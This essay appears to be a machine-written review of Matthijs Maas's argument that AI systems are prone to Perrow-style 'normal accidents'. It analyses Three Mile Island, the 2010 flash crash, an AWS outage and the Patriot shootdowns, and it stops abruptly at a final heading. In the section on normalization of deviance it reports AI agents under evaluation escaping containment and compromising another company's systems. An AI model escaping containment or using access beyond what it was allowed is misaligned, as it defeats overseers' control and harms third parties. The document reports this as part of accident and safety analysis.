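# Matthijs Maas on "normal AI accidents" and the use of Perrow's accident theory in AI governance

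## Perrow's theory and the AI accidents Maas had in mind

A "normal AI accident" is a failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that arises from how its parts fit together. Better parts and more careful operators can make such accidents rarer but can't rule them out. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the law faculty of the University of Copenhagen, presented the idea at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New Orleans in February 2018. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) argued that even AI built for one narrow task often works inside a network of fast and opaque systems, where an error can spread before anyone notices or contains it, and that regulators should therefore expect such accidents. Maas ran no experiment and gathered no new data, and called the policy advice at the end of the six-page paper "largely speculative". The argument relies on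 a theory that the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and on the claim that AI systems share the features that made that plant dangerous.

### Three Mile Island

A US government commission asked Perrow to help with its investigation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents before, but the reports from the plant persuaded him that faulty machines and careless staff did not fully explain the trouble.

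The reactor, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the reactor core, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and carried the heat to the steam generators. There it heated water in the secondary loop, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank on the primary loop, the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam above it that absorbed shocks to the pipes.

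*Book Review*, a course handout on Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, reconstructs the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped, probably because perhaps a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the purifying equipment and caused a false signal. The turbine shut down and then the reactor, but a reactor gives off heat for days after it shuts down. Emergency pumps started as designed, but two valves in their path had been left closed after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. Because the heat was not being removed, pressure rose in the primary loop and a relief valve opened, then stuck open when it should have closed as the pressure fell. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators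 thought it was shut. All of this happened within thirteen seconds.

Over the next 140 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total, poured out through the open valve. The operators had contradictory readings. Falling pressure in the reactor suggested a leak, while the rising water level in the pressurizer suggested too much water. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no gauge measured the level in the core itself, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. The water in the core was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the core emptied. The operators had been trained to fear a completely full pressurizer, which would have lost its cushion, so they cut back the emergency water. When the main coolant pumps began to shake, they switched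 those off as well. The core overheated and partly melted. Little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received an average dose of about one millirem, compared with six from a chest X-ray.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow considered each of these failures and found that none of them explained the accident on its own. The leak was trivial. The closed valves were the most blatant human error, yet investigators did not count them as an important cause. The relief valve was a known weak point that had failed at least eleven times at other plants without the same result. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency water, but some of its own experts had feared a full pressurizer as much as the operators did. Outside consultants to the regulator blamed the equipment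 design, the displays, the procedures and the training. Perrow thought the trigger hardly mattered, because each failure was survivable and it was their combination that damaged the core.

Perrow reported at length that people had foreseen the Three Mile Island accident, which is awkward for his theory. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, faced with the same stuck valve and the same misleading gauge, had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at nine percent of capacity and came to no harm. Two months later an engineer at another utility sent the regulator a report that described the mechanism. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging a warning to every plant with the equipment, but the memo stayed in the customer service division until after the accident. Perrow replied that warnings are recognisable as warnings only afterwards.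 Utilities were filing some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and an operator would have had to recall the right one before knowing what kind of accident was under way. The new instructions issued after Three Mile Island proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be changed back to something like the old ones. This is a fair defence, but it weakens the claim that the accident was unforeseeable. Some engineers had foreseen the interaction, so the theory fits its own founding case only if an accident counts as unforeseeable when the operators in the control room did not foresee it.

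### Complexity, coupling and control

Perrow's theory separates two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that somebody foresaw, and the backups built for that sequence usually deal with it. In a normal accident, which Perrow also called a system accident, several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not foresee. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains that the distinction depends on whether people anticipated the interactions, not on how many parts failed.

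Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. As he put it in a line the *Book Review* repeats, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He did once give a rate, when in 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors within five years. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but in the Soviet Union. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, and credits the reforms that followed it with a significant gain in safety. This record doesn't refute the claim that accidents must happen sooner or later. But without a rate, that claim is very hard to test, and anyone who applies it to AI faces the same difficulty.

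Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. The pressurizer gauge, for example, was working properly but misled everyone who read it. The second, tight coupling, means that there is no slack between parts, so what happens in one immediately affects the next. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while Perrow noted that those in other firms' designs took fifteen or thirty. The extra minutes are slack that operators can use to find out that their first guess was wrong.

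In the 1981 article, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms, but by the time of the book he distinguished between them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality observes in its *Normal Accidents* (2019) that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Adding slack would make complex and tightly coupled systems safer, but Psych Safety notes that these systems are also the efficient ones, and the slack would take away much of the reason for building them.

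In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow charted interactions from linear to complex on one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other. The post office is linear and loose because a problem at one counter stays there and the mail can wait a day. A dam is linear and tight because its parts interact predictably, but a failure leaves little time for recovery. Universities are complex and loose. Their departments and committees affect each other in unplanned ways, but there is so much slack that this rarely matters. Nuclear plants are complex and tight, the combination in which Perrow expected normal accidents. The axes have no units, and Perrow placed each industry by judgement, so disputes over where a new technology belongs are also matters of judgement.

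Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because a change in one part affects the next within seconds, so the response must be decided beforehand and everyone must follow it. Complexity requires local judgement, because nobody can write a rule for an interaction that nobody has imagined, so operators must be free to depart from the rules. A dam needs only central control, and a university needs only local judgement. A nuclear plant needs both, but as the *Book Review* explains, an organisation that suits one demand tends to serve the other badly. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a central rule to keep the pressurizer from filling up, which was sensible in general but wrong during that accident.

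Some researchers dispute that the two demands are irreconcilable. At the University of California, Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents: American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, which is in the same corner of the chart as Three Mile Island. They called these high reliability organisations, and researchers in this school attribute the safety record to culture and structure. Staff distrust simple explanations, report small errors promptly and treat them as symptoms of something wrong in the system. The organisations answer Perrow's dilemma directly by following the hierarchy on ordinary days and letting whoever knows most about the problem decide in an emergency, whatever their rank.

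Both schools agree that complexity and tight coupling can produce a normal accident. They disagree about whether a good enough organisation can keep preventing one. Safe records do not settle this. Roberts chose high reliability organisations for their long safe records, so the cases show that such records exist but are weaker evidence of what produced them. Perrow's side can also answer any safe record by saying that the accident has not happened yet.

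### How Maas sorts the risks of AI

To apply Perrow's theory to AI, Maas first sorts the problems that AI poses for governments "loosely" into two categories, "(ab)use" and "accident". The brackets are there because the first category includes both plain abuse, such as automated identity theft on social media, and harms that don't require malice: mass unemployment, the erosion of privacy, and surveillance or weapons technology that unsettles the balance between nuclear powers. In all these cases, many actors deploy AI on purpose and the systems broadly do what their owners want. The accident category covers cases where the systems fail to do what their owners want.

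Maas contrasts familiar AI accidents, such as those involving factory robots, self-driving cars or misbehaving chatbots, with cascades through networks of opaque systems. The nearest existing example of such a cascade is the flash crash, a sudden collapse of prices produced by trading programs reacting to one another. Maas criticizes regulators for treating the familiar cases as the model for all the rest. A robot that injures a worker does so in one place, and investigators can take the machine apart afterwards. In Perrow's vocabulary (Maas does not put it this way), this looks like a component failure accident. Someone who learns about AI accidents from such cases will look for a broken part and, according to Maas, will underestimate the frequency, scale and reach of future accidents.

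The point about scale follows fairly directly from Perrow's theory, since an error in a network can spread to more places. The point about frequency is weaker, because Maas offers no count of either sort of accident, and Perrow's theory is about why accidents are inevitable and covers little about how often they happen.

The two categories are only a rough sorting, and they overlap even within the paper. Biased algorithms appear under "(ab)use" as a source of inequality, and again in the discussion of accidents, where Maas considers sentencing software trained on biased data. Hacking also appears in both categories, as something people do with AI and as something that makes a deployed AI system more likely to fail.

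Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, raised a deeper objection to any split of this kind. They argued that "misuse" and "accident" both focus attention on the last step before the harm, whether a person's wrongdoing or a machine's failure, and away from the pressures that made that step likely. Their example was one of Maas's cases, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a third, "structural" perspective to examine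 how incentives and competition shape what people do with the technology, and how the technology in turn shapes them.

Four years later, Krueger (2023) made the complaint a moral one. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction) argued that the word "accident" excuses developers by making a disaster sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and the people responsible did not take it seriously enough. Several readers disagreed about the word. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that if any term suggests nobody was at fault, it is "structural". Steven Byrnes cited Three Mile Island, where the official inquiry had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had a point and said the main objection was to treating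 "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy.

Perrow's history helps Maas somewhat on the question of blame. In 1979, owners liked the excuse of component failure, in which one valve had stuck, the operators had mishandled it, and it would not happen again. Perrow wrote that they did not want a category of normal accidents at all, because to accept it "would be an admission of liability". If the whole system is the cause, responsibility shifts from the operator to whoever decided to build and run the system. But a developer could also use the word "inevitable" to argue that nobody should be held responsible, and nothing in the theory prevents that.

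Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection that the split hides structural causes applies to the two categories at the front of Maas's paper, but largely not to the argument that follows. Maas identifies four features that expose AI systems to normal accidents. Two of them, opacity and tight coupling, are technical. The other two, competitive pressure and the conflicting objectives of the organisations that build and run the systems, are structural causes in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The Uber engineers' decision about the brake would fit under either of these.

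## How opacity, tight coupling and speed could make AI accidents unavoidable

Maas treats the opacity of AI systems as a form of interactive complexity, so systems that are both opaque and tightly coupled have the two properties that Perrow links to normal accidents. Maas therefore writes that emerging AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for such accidents, and thinks it plausible that many are even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation.

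### Opaque models and faults that are hard to find

Maas cites an industry estimate of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, so a program of a million lines would contain at least 15,000. This applies to ordinary software as much as to AI, but machine learning adds further problems. Developers train a network on examples instead of writing its rules, and they can't read its rules from the finished network. According to Maas, nobody can formally prove how such a network will behave, its behaviour can be partly random, and no simulated test environment contains every situation it will encounter in use. Research on explaining the decisions of these networks was still at an early stage in 2018.

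Opacity is not quite what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island was a simple instrument, but it misled the operators because of how it was related to the rest of the plant. A neural network that sorts photographs, with a person checking every result, is opaque, but it is a single unreliable component that interacts with almost nothing. Opacity leads to the kind of accident Perrow described when other parts of a system act on the network's output, because nobody can predict which errors will reach them.

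Opacity also makes faults hard to locate. When an AI system goes wrong, the cause may be a broken sensor, biased training data, a virus, or an input designed to fool the model. Maas calls this a "common-mode" failure, but engineers usually use that term for one fault that disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which is closer to the engineering sense. The shuttle had a second sealing ring in case the first failed, but the first ring's failure caused the second to fail too. The spare ring had also made managers confident enough to launch in cold weather. The distinction matters because a fault that is hard to trace delays repair, while a common-mode failure in the engineering sense defeats the backup.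 AI systems could have both problems, and the second could arise if a model that checks another model has learned the same mistakes.

Opacity may also cause near misses to go unrecognised. Maas points out that for some AI applications nobody knows what a near miss would look like, and warns that "we may not get many warning shots". At the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, it was at least clear that something had gone wrong, and an engineer could write a report about it. An AI system might come close to a disastrous decision and still produce an acceptable answer, which its operators would count as a success. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count unnoticed near misses.

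### Speed and safety devices

Maas argues that many AI systems make and carry out decisions so fast that they are arguably more tightly coupled than nuclear reactors. His examples are high-frequency trading, cyberspace, the battlefield and large networks of connected devices. A human on the loop can monitor such a system and step in only if there is time to work out what is happening. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still misunderstood what was happening in the plant. If a system causes damage within seconds, even an operator who understands the problem will be too late to prevent it.

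Maas makes an exception to the argument from speed for software that advises on prison sentences. Courts act slowly enough for people to spot errors in its output, so a human in the loop can be a fairly effective safeguard. The argument therefore applies only to systems whose outputs take effect before anyone can check them.

Maas follows Perrow in warning that safety devices added to prevent accidents can also cause them. Such devices include software that monitors the system's performance, fail-safes that shut it down, and tripwires that react to suspicious behaviour. Each one adds a part that can fail unnoticed or react in a way nobody anticipated, and makes the source of a problem harder to isolate. Safety devices can also encourage automation bias, which played a role when Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

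A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could affect each other, so ten parts make 45 possible pairs. Adding two safety devices raises the number of parts by a fifth, to twelve, and the number of possible pairs by nearly half, to 66. These pair counts are upper limits, because engineers can keep most parts from affecting one another. They also leave out the danger the devices remove, which may be far more than they add.

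### Two cascades

*SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010) summarizes a report by the staff of two federal regulators on the best-known flash crash, which hit American markets on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., when prices had already been falling that day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took twenty minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, with some orders entered by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

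High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Such trading raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster because it was tied to volume. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

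Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. But many firms had their own safeguards, which paused their trading systems when prices moved too far. This was prudent for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that hardly anyone was left to buy certain shares. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

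Maas is right that safety devices can contribute to an accident, but the exchange's five-second halt was one that helped. It gave everyone slack at the same moment, while the firms' separate pauses took away buyers the market needed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed the trading records for the contract and concluded that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. They recommended using short pauses more. The crash may also not have been purely an accident. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors in 2015 charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and manipulation that included deceptive orders for the same contract just before the crash.

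In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, began in a part of the system that engineers had built to be redundant, according to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Many Amazon services in Northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB, which computers find by looking up its address in a directory. One program, the Planner, kept producing new lists of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, ran independently in different locations so that if one failed, the others could still enter the latest list in the directory.

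Late on 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind while applying a list. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it reached the database's entry, another Enactor applied the newest list and started a routine that deletes outdated ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newest list with its old one, and the routine deleted the old list. The directory now had no address for the database, and the automation couldn't repair the directory.

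Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began. The recovery set off further failures. The software that manages Amazon's servers had to re-register so many machines that its attempts expired before it could finish, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment and a failover mechanism took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers solved this by switching the mechanism off.

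These programs were conventional automation that engineers could read line by line, not learned models, so the outage is evidence about coupling and redundancy but not about opaque models. If one of the parts had been a neural network, reconstructing the sequence might have been much harder. On the other hand, AWS described the cause as a "latent defect" and set out to correct it. The company also planned to limit how much capacity the failover mechanism can remove, which adds slack, and to introduce further protections against faulty address lists, which add parts to the system.

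### Testing the link between complexity and accidents

Perrow's theory is easy to fit to accidents that have already happened, but Leveson and colleagues found that it predicts poorly where accidents will happen. Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Manufacturing is in the safest part of the chart, yet oil refineries and chemical plants, which Leveson and colleagues count as manufacturing, have many accidents.

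They blame this partly on Perrow's choice to rate whole industries, even though engineers decide how complex and tightly coupled each design will be. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. This also weakens the case for high reliability organisations, since air traffic control was one of that school's main examples. Perrow admitted a "possible circularity" in a footnote, because he might have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents, in which case the accident record can't confirm the theory.

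The comparison of accident rates is a little unfair to Perrow, who used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident each month. An accident is bound to happen eventually, but the average wait is more than eighty years, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11 percent. Most people who work with the system will never see one. If 1,000 such systems run independently, the chance that at least one has an accident in a given month is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, so a regulator who oversees them all would see an accident in most months. If the systems share a fault, they are no longer independent, and accidents may come in clusters.

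This reply is less help to Maas, who also claimed that regulators are likely to underestimate how often AI accidents will happen. The objection to rating whole industries also applies to his argument, because "AI" covers an even wider range of designs than "manufacturing". Maas partly concedes this by calling for research into which sectors and applications are most at risk.

Leveson and colleagues also dispute that complexity makes accidents inevitable. Perrow argued that attempts to make such systems safer add complexity and so make accidents more likely. Leveson and colleagues agree that this is true of redundancy, but regard it as one of the least effective and most costly ways to improve safety. Their alternative is system safety, an engineering approach that controls hazards across the whole system, starting with the first design. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless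 one, separate parts that needn't be connected, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right socket. Such measures often make a system simpler. Similarly, a developer could refuse to give an AI program access to a bank account instead of adding software to monitor its payments.

This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it makes whether accidents are "unavoidable" depend on how much we are willing to give up to prevent them. Maas allows for it in a parenthesis, where he says the risks can't be designed out "at least not without giving up on many of their benefits".

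More reliable parts would not be enough, however. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected such signals, and the software followed its specification in treating them as a sign of touchdown and shutting down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although no component had failed. Perrow's definitions assume that something fails, so on this point his critics describe a wider range of accidents than he did.

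Few people have tested the theory on accident data. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted how few tests had appeared since Perrow's book and aimed to provide one. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) reported that, in a sample of 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997, complex and tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances, and more fires and explosions. Sammarco (2005) explains the complexity index used in Wolf's research in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. The index treats a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and junctions and estimates how many states the network could be in.

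Wolf compared individual plants, so the objection about rating whole industries does not apply to this result. But the result covers only refineries, and since the index rises with the number of units and pipes, part of the effect may be that bigger plants have more places to leak. Wolf also found a statistically significant relationship between accidental releases and the resources available to a refinery, and suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process. However, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a paper on a sample of the same size and period, found no significant relationship between capital spending on health, environment and safety and either releases or injury rates.

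Sammarco, a mining safety researcher at a US government laboratory, tried to measure complexity in software. Thirty-two people operated a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting system and rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. Sammarco mapped which of the system's outputs depended on which inputs and calculated 15 measures from the map, such as the number of independent paths through it. Five of these measures correlated with the ratings, which got worse as complexity increased. Because the experiment measured opinions, it is evidence that complexity confuses users, but not that it causes accidents. Sammarco based the map on a written specification of how the system should behave. Neural networks have no comparable specification of their inner workings, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

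### From single models to linked agents

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI differently from Maas on Perrow's chart. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, they rated current AI as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled too, like nuclear plants. Their rating of current AI doesn't quite fit their own case study, in which children ordered toys through Amazon's voice assistant without their parents realising. Bianchi and colleagues took this as an example of tight coupling between speech recognition, outside services and a credit card. The rating evidently depends largely on whether the system is the model alone or everything that acts on its output. For a car controlled through a language model, they suggested a confirmation screen, which would loosen the coupling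 by making the car wait for the driver.

Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's list. The first is availability. Few people can build a reactor, but almost anyone can run an AI model, and with enough users, an accident that is very unlikely for any one of them becomes likely to happen to someone. The second is incompleteness, meaning that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar data. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time. Normal accidents require several failures to coincide, which happens more often when each part fails often.

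The main reason for calling AI loosely coupled has weakened since 2023. By 2026, AI models commonly work as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, sometimes in large teams where one agent acts on another's output. This makes unplanned interactions more likely, but the coupling can still be tight or loose. There is little slack when agents can spend money or change files without waiting for anyone, but plenty when their work sits in a queue until a person approves it.

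Much of the research on what could go wrong between agents still relies on constructed cases. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, gathered risks from earlier literature and added two scenarios of their own. In the first, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid, where herding makes prices volatile, much as it did in 2010. The agents may also collude without an explicit agreement. In the second, interactions between agents in social welfare amount to an unofficial system of social scoring. Scenarios can make such failures easier to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how often the failures will happen. The welfare scenario also involves a harm that Perrow's theory doesn't cover well, since social scoring could spread gradually and do damage even in a system with plenty of slack.

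## How organisational goals and competition raise the risk

The third and fourth features in the argument are the conflicting goals of the organisations behind AI systems and the competition between these organisations. Maas expects both to make these technical problems worse.

### Anomalies that go unreported

An engineer working towards a release date may notice something odd but seemingly insignificant, and let it pass because reporting it would be inconvenient. Secrecy also stops companies from learning from each other's mistakes, since a developer that publishes the details of a security incident might reveal its model's architecture or initial settings. Operators trade safety against performance. Maas's example is software that probes computer networks for weaknesses, which is useful partly because it finds unintuitive solutions and tries them quickly. Operators also face Perrow's dilemma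 between central and local control, since automating a function makes it faster but leaves less room for a flexible response to errors.

Maas argues from incentives and does not name an AI company that buried a report. The reasoning is plausible, and Three Mile Island partly supports it. A warning memo stalled in Babcock & Wilcox's customer service division, but it did not take deadline pressure or trade secrecy for that to happen.

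People can also come to accept an anomaly as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the seals of the booster rockets and openly documented it. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. By the night before the fatal launch, the engineers who feared the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove it safe.

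In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. Competition pressures them to release products, and they treat each release without a disaster as evidence of safety. Safety findings may not reach the people who decide on releases, and the companies write and enforce many of the policies meant to restrain them. If this is right, Maas's worry that nobody would recognise a near miss in an AI system was too narrow, because the shuttle engineers recognised theirs and the warnings still lost their effect.

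Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", because the public record, including the departures of safety researchers and the frequent rewriting of safety policies, also fits companies that are learning as they go. They suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate normalization. They have not yet run that test. One event they cite is mixed evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's working systems. OpenAI published a report on the incident the following month, which is more openness than Maas's argument would lead one to expect, though a break-in at another company is harder to keep quiet than an odd test result.

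### Rivalry and the "flash war"

Maas's fourth feature is competition, especially between armed forces. Rivals must act on incomplete and unreliable data, they speed up to stay ahead of each other, and they interfere with each other's systems. An attacker can alter an input to fool a neural network, without access to the network's training data, and can make the alteration invisible to humans.

Maas draws on Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre observes that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon has an enemy looking for ways to make it fail. Rivalry can also make an innocent error more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The officer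 on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Soviet leaders could have asked Washington over the hotline, but they would have had only minutes to decide and little reason to believe the answer.

Before Scharre, the political scientist Scott Sagan had applied Perrow's theory to the military in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which studied false alarms and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. John Borrie extended it to autonomous weapons in a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), and argued that pairing people with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm. Scharre added that autonomy can increase the scale of an accident. If a drone needs a person's approval for each strike,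 its controller can stop it after one bad shot, but a fully autonomous drone can keep firing until its ammunition runs out. A whole fleet with the same software may also make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers almost never do.

At the extreme, Maas warns of a "flash war", in which two sides' automated forces react to each other and escalate unexpectedly. This has never happened, and the case for it is mostly an analogy with the flash crash of 2010. The analogy is imperfect because a government can keep a human decision between a warning and an attack, whereas trading programs could act on each other's orders at once. But a government that removes that decision is in a worse position than the traders were, because nobody can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

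Maas also expects a technology race to push states and companies into deploying barely tested systems. Scharre later argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. But he thought the perception of a race could still lead countries to cut corners on testing, and Maas's argument depends only on that perception.

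### Do the two exceptions still hold?

One of the two exceptions Maas allows covers decisions that human institutions slow down, as courts do with sentencing software. Maas wrote that institutions do this "for now", and the exception depends on their staying slow and on what people do with the extra time. A judge may have hours to question a risk score, but a score that is slightly too high looks like any other, and a bias may show only when somebody compares many scores.

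The exception depends on how software is used, not on its type. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, gives the example of face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where it found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich could imagine a police force using it reliably if people checked every alarm, but he could not imagine reliable use in a camera worn by an officer confronting someone believed to be armed. The software would be much the same, but the officer would not have the slack needed to check its alarms.

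Maas's other exception is for sectors such as health care and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation and even rivals may share what they learn. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note that both sectors have long used systems for reporting adverse events, and they propose the same for advanced AI. But a shared interest in safety has not always prevented repeat accidents. Macrae (2021) describes a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla controlled by its Autopilot software drove under the side of a truck, and a crash in 2019 in which another Tesla model did the same.

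A worse example comes from aviation, the usual model of a safety-minded industry. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus, modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Managers at the US aviation regulator overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Presumably nobody at Boeing or the regulator wanted a crash. The exception therefore seems to depend less on shared interests than on independent investigators and working channels for bad news, which a sector can lack even when everyone in it wants to avoid accidents.

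### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated in lower, busier airspace, where it was much easier to misidentify objects.

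In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three "friendly fire" incidents:

- **23 March.** A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time, according to the official summary quoted by The Register (2004). Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew approved the shot, which killed both airmen.
- **25 March.** A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, without casualties.
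- **2 April.** A Patriot battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, counts these as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Scharre counts two out of 11, or 18 percent. The F-16 incident, in which Patriot never fired, probably explains the difference, since adding one to both of Scharre's figures gives Ding's. Either share is alarming, but allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the risk in any single encounter was very small.

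Maas reads the shootdowns as cases of automation bias in a complex, fast system, where operators nominally in the loop approved a wrong action out of habit. This describes the Tornado case fairly well. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the aircraft would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed. But it also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew's apparent psychological weakness was therefore partly a result of Army policy, which makes the case better evidence for Maas's third feature than for automation bias alone.

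Among the other causes, the inquiry criticised the loose criteria the computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles and the rules that let the crew fire in self-defence. In a statement recorded in Hansard (2004), the minister added that the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have marked it as an ally, had failed, and concluded that no single cause was to blame.

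The F/A-18 case is closer to what Perrow had in mind. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but they left the system in automatic mode. Then interference, probably between radars, produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, they fired. The Patriot missile searched for a target that was not there and, in Hawley's account, found the F/A-18. The standby rule was a safety measure, so the case also supports Maas's warning about safeguards.

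### Ding's alternative

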